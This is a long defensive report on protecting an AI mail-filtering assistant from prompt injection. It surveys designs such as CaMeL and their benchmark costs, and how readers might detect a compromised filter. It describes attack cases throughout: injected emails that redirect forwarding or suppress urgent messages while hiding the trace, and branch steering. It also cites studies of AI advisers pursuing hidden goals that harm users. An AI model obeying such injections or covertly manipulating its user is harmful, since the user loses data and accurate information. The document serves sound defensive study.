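Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. If an assistant has all three, an attacker's text can instruct it to send out data from the user's mailbox, and removing any one of them prevents this theft.

A mail filter has to read both private data and untrusted text, so its developer has to remove its ability to send data out. Removing the "send" button is not enough. Willison points out that loading an image, or offering a link for the user to click, can also carry data to an outsider, because the web address can contain the stolen text. A cautious developer would therefore make the filter show its summaries as plain text and load nothing from outside.

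Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent that acts without human supervision should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. Meta gives three ways to make an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot safe under the rule. Email-Bot could read mail only from trusted senders, work without any private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

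Only the last version suits the reader in this report. Restricting the filter to trusted senders would exclude the newsletters and strangers' messages it is supposed to sort, and a filter without access to private data couldn't read the mailbox. The last version is stricter than it sounds, because archiving a message or saving a preference to memory also changes something. A filter that does either without asking arguably has all three properties.

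Some products already limit what a fooled assistant can do. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a connector that gives AI assistants access to Proton mailboxes. In its "organise" setting, the assistant can file, label and draft mail, but the connector doesn't give it the five tools that send mail. When sending is switched on, the connector refuses to send to any address that has appeared only in a message body or attachment. The user can allow such an address by editing a settings file that the assistant can't reach.

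Considus is describing its own product and gives no test results, but ordinary code enforces these rules, so persuading the model doesn't change them. The connector also requires a marker that the user has confirmed a message. The assistant sets that marker itself, and Considus admits that a thoroughly fooled assistant could set it without asking the user. The address rule allows replies to whoever sent a message, who may be the attacker.

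### CaMeL on a morning's mail

Suppose the reader asks the assistant to summarise today's mail and forward the invoice to their accountant. This ordinary request needs all three of Meta's properties. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues designed a system called CaMeL for such cases and presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the work between two models and a piece of ordinary software called an interpreter, which runs a program line by line. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The reader's request would go through these steps:

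1. The first model, the planner, receives the reader's request and a description of the available tools, but none of the mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python: fetch today's messages, summarise each one, find the invoice, forward it to the accountant's address in the contacts list, and show the summaries.
2. The interpreter starts the program and fetches the messages. It attaches tags to each one that record where it came from and who may read it.
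3. When the program needs a summary, the interpreter passes the message to the second model, which is quarantined. This model reads the mail but has no tools, and can only return a value, such as a piece of text or the number of the message that contains the invoice.
4. The interpreter stores each returned value with tags derived from the message it came from. The planner never receives the value.
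5. Before forwarding anything, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy, which might allow mail to go only to people in the reader's contacts. If the action breaks the policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the reader.

One of the messages might tell the assistant to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The quarantined model may well be fooled, but it has no tool for forwarding mail, and the planner wrote the program before either model received the message. The injection can only alter the value that the quarantined model returns (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*).

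In 2023, Willison proposed separating the two models, without the tags and policies, but Debenedetti and colleagues found that an injection could still do harm. If a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in an email and write to him, the quarantined model has to extract the address, and an injection can make it return the attacker's address instead. In CaMeL, the address keeps a tag showing that it came from an email, so the policy can refuse it or require the user's approval.

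The table shows what an injection could still change in the invoice request, if the policy checks only who receives the mail.

| Value | Where it comes from | Worst an injection can do | Does the policy stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accountant's address | The reader's contacts | Nothing | No need |
| Which message is the invoice | The quarantined model | Choose a fraudulent invoice or an unrelated private message | No, because the accountant is an approved recipient |
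| The summaries | The quarantined model | Make them false | No, because they go only to the reader |

### What the protection costs

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compared CaMeL's published results on the AgentDojo benchmark with those of an undefended agent, both using GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 57.7% of the time against the undefended agent and never against CaMeL. With no attacks, CaMeL completed 53.6% of the tasks and the undefended agent 83.0%. Under attack, CaMeL completed 54.5% and the undefended agent 50.0%. CaMeL also used almost three times as many tokens.

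Other studies have found a greater loss of usefulness. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL resisted all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own design. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 runs in which CaMeL, using a model called MiniMax-M2.7, stopped the attack but left the user's task unfinished. In 4,706 of them, the program made at most two tool calls, typically fetching the information and then stopping. An assistant that stops this early is hard to hijack, so part of CaMeL's good security score came from leaving tasks unfinished.

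Policies further reduce how many ordinary tasks the system completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies on and off. With them on, it blocked every attack in the completed runs but finished only 18 of 48 ordinary tasks. With them off, it finished about twice as many, but some attacks succeeded.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less with better models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested systems of several cooperating agents on professional tasks in October. Running each agent under CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the strongest two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They used no policies, so the reduction might be larger in a deployed system.

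Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, consider such comparisons unfair. Researchers usually test the secure agent with no human help. They argue that a person would in practice need to approve every consequential action by the undefended agent, and that its score ignores this work. They therefore count approvals as well as completed tasks. Their agent, Prudentia, needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES, an earlier secure design, without completing fewer tasks.

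Prudentia reduces the number of approvals it needs partly by asking the user to endorse a whole message. If an email lists ten things to do, the user can endorse it once instead of approving ten actions. This would suit a busy user, but it is risky if the message contains text they can't see. Debenedetti and colleagues worry that people who receive constant requests for approval may tire and start agreeing to everything.

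A score of zero successful attacks on AgentDojo is weak evidence of security by itself. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, with no added defence, resisted all 949 attacks in their version of the benchmark. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also got zero on AgentDojo, using only a model that cleaned the text first, and concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too weak. CaMeL's design is a better argument for it, because the planner finishes the program before an email is opened, so the email can't add a step to it, however cleverly it is worded.

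### Repairs and extensions

The designs that followed in 2026 mostly keep CaMeL's division of labour. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the planner's program before it runs, so that problems aren't discovered halfway through the task. Software maps every path the program could take and tests the paths against rules such as "never send a message to an address taken from untrusted text". If a path breaks a rule, the software describes that path to the planner, which tries again. The map simplifies loops and may cause the software to reject some safe programs.

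Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks where values come from. For example, a program might set a marker to "rich" and change it only if the bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the interpreter skips the change and never tags the marker as secret, even though the marker now reveals that the balance is high. They built a small programming language for agents and used computer-checked proofs to show that its tracking has no such gaps. Their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks while completing about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies.

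Peters-Gill and colleagues found a different weakness, which can arise when one assistant passes its summaries to another. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL: a coordinator, an agent that read a database and an agent that sent notifications. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details, but the database contained an instruction to email the details to an outsider. The coordinator had the data summarised and included the summary in its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and its planner added an email to the outsider.

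The summary still contained the injection, and the handover had turned untrusted text into a trusted request. The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL.

Some designers accept a weaker guarantee in return for flexibility. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues) uses fixed rules to check actions that clearly match the user's request and has a model judge the rest. On AgentDojo, it completed 87.6% of ordinary tasks and let 0.34% of attacks through. On AgentLure, a benchmark in which the right action depends on what the documents contain, 5.94% of attacks succeeded.

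Liang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a bill that contains the correct account number and a planted demand for an extra "service fee" to another account. Both payments use the same tool, and both account numbers come from the same document, so a rule based on the tool or the source of the data can't separate the legitimate payment from the fraudulent one.

### Safe actions, false summaries

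None of these designs ensures that a summary is accurate. Suppose the bank writes that a form is due on 3 June, and hidden text in the message causes the quarantined model to return "30 June". The false date passes every check because the planner's program is unchanged, no private data leaves the mailbox, the interpreter correctly records that the summary came from the message, and the policy allows the reader to see their own mail.

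Debenedetti and colleagues accept this limit. They did not design CaMeL to stop an attack that only makes the assistant misstate what an email contains, provided that no private data leaks. They suggest that the software could at least use the interpreter's tags to show where a statement came from. Meta's rule also doesn't cover false information in the agent's response, which Meta classes among the "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection.

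That ranking is reasonable for an agent that moves money or changes a company's software, but it fits a filter badly because a filter produces almost only text. The reader also has every permission the assistant lacks. A summary that gives the wrong account number for an invoice can lead the reader to make a payment that the policy would have blocked the assistant from making.

Garby and colleagues describe a similar boundary, the "semantic limit" of defences that track where data comes from. In both successful attacks on their agent, the user had asked it to read a file and make whatever payment it specified. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, but the agent still did exactly what its user had requested. They place an AgentDojo attack on CaMeL among the same leftover cases. That attack succeeded only because the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and they blame the benchmark's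 crude scoring. This seems right for an agent that books hotels, but an assistant that repeats a planted review to its user helps the attacker, who wants people to read it.

The choice of what to show is no better protected than the summary. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner writes a program with many branches for different conditions, such as a cookie notice appearing, and a quarantined model reports which condition is true. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. But an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could send it down the wrong branch, to a website the attacker controlled. The researchers call this branch steering.

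A filter's program mainly repeats one such branch 200 times: if the item is important, show it. The quarantined model decides whether each item is important by reading text that the sender chose. A hostile sender can therefore get an item into the reader's 12 without adding a step to the program.

These designs limit the kinds of false information a fooled model can pass on. The program can require the quarantined model to return a date or a number instead of free text, so it can't return a fake warning with a telephone number, although the date or number may still be wrong.

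### One context for each item

An attacker who can't make the model send anything might still try to bury someone else's message by influencing how the model scores a whole batch. Scoring each item in a separate context prevents this. The model receives the reader's preferences and a single item, returns a score from 0 to 10, and starts afresh with the next item. Ordinary code then sorts the items by score.

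Garby and colleagues' language has a command called "fork", which saves the conversation so far, lets the model process one item, then restores the saved version without that item. In their example, the model learns once how to extract postcodes and then handles three addresses, none of which can affect the others. Irarrázaval had to make a similar change to Fiu because obvious attacks in a batch of emails changed how the model treated the other emails.

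If the model scores each item in a separate context, a hostile item can raise its own score but can't lower another item's. If the filter always shows 12 items, each hostile item that gets in still displaces one legitimate item. Showing every item above a fixed score would prevent this, but the list would be longer on some days.

The protection is easy to lose at a later stage. If a model combines the 12 chosen items into one morning briefing, their texts share a context again, and one item can distort the summary of another. To prevent this, the software would have to summarise each item separately and use ordinary code to list the summaries. A memory that the model updates after each item would also let one item influence how the model handles later ones.

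Scoring each item in a separate context also uses more tokens. If the preferences and standing instructions take up 2,000 tokens and an average item 500, scoring 200 items separately takes 500,000 input tokens, compared with 120,000 in ten batches of 20. The model also can't detect that one message corrects another. If a school announces a closure at seven and cancels the closure at eight, the reader may see both notices, or only the first. Code could group messages by sender and subject, which would help in the simplest cases.

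### Asking each source separately

Separate contexts stop one item from interfering with another, but they don't show which item is true. When several sources cover the same question, the assistant can answer from each one separately and count the answers. Xiang and colleagues developed this idea in 2024 in RobustRAG, a system that answers questions from documents found by a search. The model answers from each document in isolation, and a fixed procedure combines the answers. For some questions, the researchers could prove that the final answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in a limited number of the documents.

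A simple vote shows why such a guarantee is possible. Suppose that ten newspapers report on the bypass, and the assistant asks what it will cost. Eight reports give answer A and two give answer B. Changing one report from A to B takes a vote from A and adds one to B, which reduces A's lead by two. If *a* and *b* are the numbers of votes, then *k* corrupted sources can't reverse the result as long as

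*a* − *b* > 2*k*.

Here A leads by six votes. Two corrupted sources could reduce that lead to two, so A would still win, but three could produce a tie. The attacker's skill makes no difference, because even the most persuasive report counts as only one vote.

The guarantee depends on counting sources correctly. Thirty versions of one press release should count as one vote, and so should a network of propaganda sites, but ordinary code can't always tell which sources belong together. An attacker may also influence which ten documents the search finds, and if six of them are the attacker's, the vote will favour the attacker.

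Voting also protects only against a corrupted minority. If most of the newspapers have copied the same honest mistake, the mistake will pass the vote. A filter that showed only what most sources agreed on would also hide true stories that only one newspaper has discovered, including early warnings. It would be safer to use the vote to decide how confidently the summary states a claim, and to keep minority reports available.

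Free-text answers are harder to tally than short ones because two accurate summaries may share few words. One of RobustRAG's procedures collects keywords that appear in enough of the separate answers and has the model write a final answer from them. For a news briefing, software could count votes on particular facts, such as the cost of a road or the date of a decision, but there is no obvious way to do this for an article's emphasis.

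### When there is only one source

Voting doesn't help with most personal mail, because the information comes from a single source. For example, only the bank has written about the form, and only the school has announced tomorrow's closure. A's lead is then one vote, and corrupting that one source is enough to reverse it. The formula guarantees a correct result only if *k* is zero, which assumes that no attack has occurred.

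Running the model five times on the same email would produce five answers that all depend on the same text. A second model might help if it had different weaknesses. Foerster and colleagues tested such a check, with an independent model reviewing what the first had reported about the screen. But they also designed altered images that led the first model to give the answers its checker would expect, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two sources.

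The software can check some facts against a source outside the message. It could compare the account number on an invoice with the one on the supplier's earlier invoices, or check a school closure notice against the school's website. But a new supplier has no earlier invoices, and a notice sent to one family may not appear on any website.

If there is no second source, ordinary code in the filter could copy the sentence containing the deadline from the visible part of the email and show it beside the summary. A fooled model might choose the wrong sentence, but it couldn't insert a date the sender never wrote. If the sender is lying about the deadline, both the copied sentence and the summary will be false.

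## How could a reader notice that the filter has been compromised?

The reader can check the 12 items on the screen, for example by looking up a date that seems odd, but never sees the 188 that the assistant dropped. A false summary is almost as hard to catch as a missing item, because it reads like a true one and most summaries are true. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) evaluated 41,331 news summaries from three browsers and found them broadly accurate. After months of good summaries, a reader has little reason to check the next one.

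Some attacks are designed to leave no sign. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which attackers usually had to make a model do something harmful and also keep any trace of it out of the model's answer. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing message gets the assistant to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise normal summary. Here one sender's text hides another sender's message, which is the risk that the peer-review experiments couldn't measure.

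The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of which have since been replaced. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although contestants knew more about the user's conversation than a real attacker normally would. Concealment often failed. When a model carried out the harmful action, its answer met the contest's conditions, which always included concealment, roughly half the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about a quarter of the time for Opus 4.5. An attentive reader might therefore catch some attacks from the wording of an answer.

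### How often people check

Most people don't open the sources cited in an AI summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* followed 900 American adults who let an app record their browsing in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, typically 67 words long. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was a summary, compared with 15% when there wasn't. They were also more likely to end their browsing session on a page with a summary (26% of visits) than on one without (16%).

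*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same data and found that the last two differences remained after allowing for the type of question and each person's habits, though it can't show that the summaries caused those differences. The 1% figure is slightly too low, because the researchers collected at most three cited sources per summary. Some searches, such as checking when a shop closes, also don't require a click. Still, a reader who opened sources at the 1% rate in a daily briefing of 12 items would open one about every eight days.

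People seem to check only a little more in experiments. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. They could check a citation by moving the mouse over its number, but they did so for only 9.8% of the answers that had citations. Citations made people trust the answers more, even when the researchers had taken the links at random from other people's questions. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that ChatGPT's users checked references more than other chatbots' users did, but still clicked on them only about 12% of the time.

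People vary widely around these averages. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants answered six questions with a chatbot's help, and 82 of them consulted outside sources for every question, while 63 never did.

### What a slanted summary does

Slanted summaries change what people think. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health topics. Each page had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Attitudes moved towards the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. They moved more when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle.

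A compromised filter could sway its reader without saying anything false. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 people accurate accounts of two historical events, written either by GPT-4o or for Wikipedia. Compared with Wikipedia's accounts, GPT-4o's moved opinions on a five-point scale 0.21 points to the left when given a deliberate liberal framing, 0.11 points to the right when given a conservative one, and 0.1 points to the left when no slant was requested. A filter could slant its summaries this way every day, but the study didn't test whether small shifts add up.

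UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports a much larger effect. Of 70 participants, those who read AI summaries of product reviews said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. But the researchers had picked cases in which the summary drastically changed the review's tone, so this is closer to a worst case.

Reading the original can correct a false impression left by a compromised filter. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people judge four Amazon products, first from the seller's description, then from either an AI summary or customers' reviews, and finally from the other. The researchers had altered some of the summaries, for example by turning praise into complaints. Whichever of the two sources people saw first anchored their judgement. Reviews could dislodge an impression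 created by a summary, but the reverse wasn't true. Participants often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

Readers can't count on feeling that something is wrong. In a study reported by Scientific American, people who wrote with a biased autocomplete tool shifted towards its position. They tended not to notice the bias or the change in their own views, and warning them made no difference. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that stressing this risk made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions in medical decisions. Perhaps warnings help more when there is a right answer to look for.

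A reader who distrusted every summary would also resist the accurate ones. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot was less able to talk people out of misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased.

### Approvals that become routine

If the assistant asks permission before it acts, a strange request might alert the reader, but only if the reader is still reading the requests. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and the number of comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. The reviewers who became more approving were also the ones whose comments fell most, which looks more like habit than a reasonable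 response to better code, though the code may have improved.

Users often approve permission prompts without reading them carefully. In a small survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users of AI agents said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompts, and only three read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes this to the number of prompts, which can reach hundreds in a session, and to their wording, which shows a command but not what it will do. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Most readers know less about software than these people, and they will probably also rush through or skip any daily check that nearly always finds nothing.

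### Checking ten dropped items

Suppose the software keeps the 188 dropped items and each day shows the reader 10 of them at random. If an attacker has suppressed one item, the chance that it is among the 10 is 10/188, or 5.3%. If the attacker suppresses one item on the same subject every day, the chance of finding at least one in a 30-day month is

1 − (1 − 10/188)^30 ≈ 81%.

The table gives the chances for other amounts of checking.

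| Dropped items checked each day | One item suppressed once | One a day for a week | One a day for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7% | 17% | 55% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 32% | 81% |
| 20 | 10.6% | 54% | 97% |
| 50 | 26.6% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

Random checks are almost useless against a single suppression. To have an even chance of finding the item, the reader would have to check 94 of the 188, which defeats the purpose of having a filter. The reader may also find it too late, as with a notice that the school is closed tomorrow. Sustained suppression is easier to catch because the reader gets another chance every day. With 10 checks a day, the reader finds the first suppressed item after about 19 days on average. That is soon enough to notice that the assistant has been hiding criticism of the bypass, though perhaps not before the council votes.

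All these figures hold only if the reader recognises suppressed items as things the filter should have shown. A reader who recognises only half of them gets the same results from 10 checks as one who recognises them all gets from five, so the monthly figure falls from 81% to 55%.

The filter's ordinary errors make deliberate suppression harder to recognize. If one dropped item in 50 is an ordinary error, a month of checks will turn up about six of those, along with one or two items that the attacker suppressed. A single wrongly dropped article about the bypass is therefore weak evidence of an attack. Two would be more suspicious, but the chance of finding at least two in a month is only 48%. At half a minute per item, the checks take five minutes a day, or two and a half hours a month.

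### A log with reasons

A list of everything the filter dropped lets the reader search instead of sampling. Someone who wonders why they have heard nothing about the bypass can search for that word and find every suppressed article that mentions it in a few seconds. A reader with no particular suspicion can still choose a better sample. If 20 of the 188 items came from people in the contacts list, checking 10 of those gives a 50% chance of catching a single suppressed message among them.

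Ordinary code should record the sender and subject line of each dropped item in a list that the assistant cannot edit. If the model adds its reason for dropping each item, the reader can spot a misunderstood preference, such as a dislike of advertising that has started to block charity newsletters. The reasons are much less useful against an attack, which could make the model label a school's notice as a routine newsletter.

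The log also omits any item that a spam filter or someone on the path removed before it arrived. Comparing the log's total with the number of messages on the mail server would expose losses between the two, but not earlier ones. Few people will read the whole log, since 188 lines take more than six minutes at two seconds a line. Dziemian and colleagues similarly say that the records AI agents keep of their actions are usually too long and complex for people to inspect.

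### Planted test items

The reader can also send the filter something it ought to show and see whether it appears. For example, a friend could email a link to a serious article against the bypass. If an attacker is suppressing everything against the bypass, the first test will reveal it, whereas random checks would take weeks. The test item has to be clearly important by the reader's own rules, or an ordinary ranking decision will look like sabotage.

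A test covers only the subjects the reader thought of, and it can't catch the suppression of one particular message or of a sender the friend can't imitate. Each test takes a minute or two, or almost no time if software sends the tests and reports only failures.

Test items can also measure the reader's attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes "habituation testing", in which reviewers receive harmless but wrong proposals to see whether they notice. The software blocks any action they approve before it takes effect. A reading assistant could insert one false summary a month and correct it the same day. Some readers would hate this, but it would show them whether they were still checking the summaries.

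### Quotations beside the summary

If the assistant's summary includes a sentence copied from the original, the reader can catch a wrong date or an invented amount without opening the original. Reading 12 such sentences takes about a minute a day. They don't help the reader notice dropped items, false sources or a true sentence that gives a misleading impression.

The quotation needs to be on the screen, because hardly anyone will click to see it. A link alone might make readers trust a bad summary more, since Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers more with irrelevant links than with none. The Amazon experiment also suggests putting the quotation above the summary, so that the sender's words make the first impression. Nobody seems to have tested that arrangement in a mail program.

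### A second assistant

A reader could give the same 200 items to an assistant from another provider and look at where the two disagree. This helps less if both models make the same mistakes, and evidence suggests they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them.

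Other studies also report that different models tend to make mistakes on the same tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together exactly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that when models decided by majority vote, choosing a more varied group removed only about one in ten wrong answers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research on software in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as independent errors would have allowed.

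Those studies measured errors that no attacker had caused. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in the contest and tried them on other models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A second assistant would therefore catch only about 19% to 56% of the attacks that get past the reader's main assistant if the main one is harder to fool, but it could catch nearly all of them if the second is harder to fool. These numbers come from older models and a selected set of attacks, which didn't always work again even on the model they had first beaten.

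A second assistant is most useful against tampering that affects only one provider. If a company secretly told its model to ignore certain sources, as happened with Grok, another company's model would probably still show them. A poisoned source would mislead both assistants, however, because both would receive the same articles.

Comparing two assistants' selections takes a moderate amount of extra attention. If each assistant picks 12 items and they agree on eight, the reader has four extra items to look at, and most of those will reflect ordinary differences in judgement. The loss of privacy is more serious, since a second company now receives all the reader's mail. Relaxing whenever the two agree would also be a mistake. Some participants in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) had a better habit of using AI tools for a first verdict on a claim, then confirming it by hand.

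### Senders who skip the filter

Messages that the reader must see are safer left unfiltered. The reader lists a few senders, such as the school, the bank and close family, and ordinary code delivers their messages in full. No text elsewhere in the mailbox can hide these messages or change their meaning. Unlike the other checks, this protects against the suppression of a single message without relying on luck or the reader's suspicion.

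The list doesn't help with a first letter from a stranger, or with a message that someone removed before it reached the mailbox. It also gives impostors a direct route to the reader, so the code should check the sender's digital signature and not just the name. Someone who breaks into the school's real account would still pass this check. The reader also receives everything the listed senders write, including the bank's advertisements. If the list adds five messages a day, the reader has 17 items to read instead of 12.

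Messages that bypass the filter can also test it. The software could run the filter on a copy of each one and record whether the filter would have blocked it. If it would have blocked a school's notice that it is closed tomorrow, the reader learns that something is wrong and still knows to keep the children at home.

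## Is a reader safer with such an assistant or without one?

People without an assistant also read a filtered selection. A spam filter removes some of their mail, and a platform's software picks most of the posts they see. As Forethought points out, platforms that depend on advertising earn more when people stay longer, so they favour whatever keeps people scrolling, even if those people later regret the time. The assistant should therefore be compared with two flawed alternatives: reading all 200 items alone and letting a feed choose.

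### The case for delegating

Gwern's argument starts with a great-aunt whose voicemail was always full. Her daughter explained that this was deliberate. The great-aunt had received so many phone scams that she no longer trusted herself to handle calls, so her daughter screened them all. Gwern expects to be in the same position within a few years. Gwern is already sometimes unsure whether a text is AI-written, and has given up on large parts of social media as a source of information.

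AI can produce fakes that support one another. For example, a supposed whistleblower backed up a viral post about food delivery with AI-generated evidence, and anyone who checked the post against that evidence would have found that they agreed. Gwern also expects attackers everywhere to use open models, which have usually been 6 to 12 months behind the leading ones, against any target they can find.

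Gwern proposes a "guardian angel", an assistant that would learn to share its owner's values. It would screen every message and do much of its owner's other work, asking many questions at first and eventually only a few hard ones a day. A permanent log would record everything it learned from, so the owner could move to a better model by training it on the same log. The ability to upgrade is important to the argument because human readers lack it. Gwern labels confidence in the idea only as "possible" and presents it as one layer of defence among several.

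Forethought is less concerned with attackers. It expects assistants to improve people's decisions, which are often made under pressure or without information they had no time to gather. An assistant could quickly compile a briefing that would take a team of analysts days, or suggest waiting before sending an angry email. But Forethought thinks it is often better for assistants to inform people's decisions than to take them over. It also describes "fallen angels", assistants that would use the same abilities to manipulate their users.

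The story of the great-aunt also shows that screening can block legitimate calls. The arrangement blocked a call from Gwern, a relative with a harmless request, who got an answer only by knowing the daughter's number. A stranger with an equally good reason to call would probably have given up, and the great-aunt would never have known about the call.

She would also be among the last to get a guardian angel. Gwern suggests designing for a cost of more than $1,000 a month, selling first to people such as chief executives and researchers, and offering cheaper versions later.

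### What the critics doubt

Critics of the proposal object first to the cloud hosting, because an intruder could use the assistants against their owners. This would give the intruder more than access to a mailbox would, because they could use the model to predict how its owner would react to a lie before sending it.

The critics also doubt that the angel could keep up with the strongest attackers. The angel needs a model that someone can keep training, which probably means an open one unless a leading company cooperates. Gwern estimates that using an open model would put the angel 6 to 12 months behind. He expects upgrades and a general advantage for defenders to make up for this, but doesn't measure that advantage. The best reply to the critics is that most senders don't have the strongest attacks, so a filter that is a year behind could still stop many attacks. This is a good argument for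 adding a filter to the reader's own judgement, but a weaker one for replacing that judgement.

The third objection is that the assistant may not be loyal. Gwern calls the angel trustworthy because it is "by definition, allied with its principal", meaning its owner. One critic replies that a copy of someone's values need not be that person's ally. For example, if the owner wants personal credit, a faithful copy might want the credit for itself. Gwern would deal with such problems by having the angel check with its owner often, and argues that only the owner can judge how well the angel understands its owner.

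People are poor judges of whether an adviser is acting in their interest. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o gave people advice while pursuing a hidden goal. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the adviser as helpful. A fivefold increase in the odds would raise a 20% chance of choosing badly to 56%.

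Counting a model's attempts at manipulation wouldn't settle the question either. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* also cites a study of 10,101 people in which a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. A better test of loyalty, which nobody has yet run on a guardian angel, would compare the owner's actual decisions with and without the angel.

### How well people spot deception

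Some evidence already supports Gwern's fear. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) cites official US data showing that older people's reports of high-loss impersonation scams more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2024. In a small experiment in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), people chatted for a week with a human partner and an AI partner, without knowing that either was an AI. They trusted the AI more and were more likely to do what it asked. Twenty of 22 people correctly picked out the AI, but only after the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI.

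How often people fall for phishing depends heavily on the message. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) gives a rate of about 9% to 20% in controlled simulations. *Cross-model evaluation of phishing detectors against LLM-generated emails* reports that 54% of recipients clicked on a link in one fully automated campaign of personalised messages. The attacker's knowledge of the target also seems to matter a great deal. In an 11-month study of about 9,000 staff, described in *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026), AI-written emails succeeded 9.76% of the time when they used internal information about the organisation, but only 0.21% when they used outside information. People who had fallen for earlier campaigns were two to three times as susceptible, even after training.

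### Whether models do better

Current models handle familiar phishing very well. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested six AI email agents on phishing messages from public collections. The agents caught every message and obeyed none of the requests.

The researchers then had a language model write new phishing emails and revise its approach based on what fooled each agent. They excluded prompt injections, so the emails had to rely on persuasion. Four of the six agents, including one running on GPT-5.4, did much worse on emails adapted to them. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash held up well, and Sonnet 5 also caught every email adapted to the other five. When Tan and colleagues tested a general version of the method on nine further agents, four caught fewer than 10% of the emails and complied with more than 45%.

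The most effective emails presented the request as the next step in work already under way, such as a colleague asking for a password needed to finish a project. When Tan and colleagues replaced this approach with appeals to authority and urgency, the two agents they retested caught every email. The tests used small batches, so the percentages are uncertain. The researchers didn't show the emails to people, who might have done no better.

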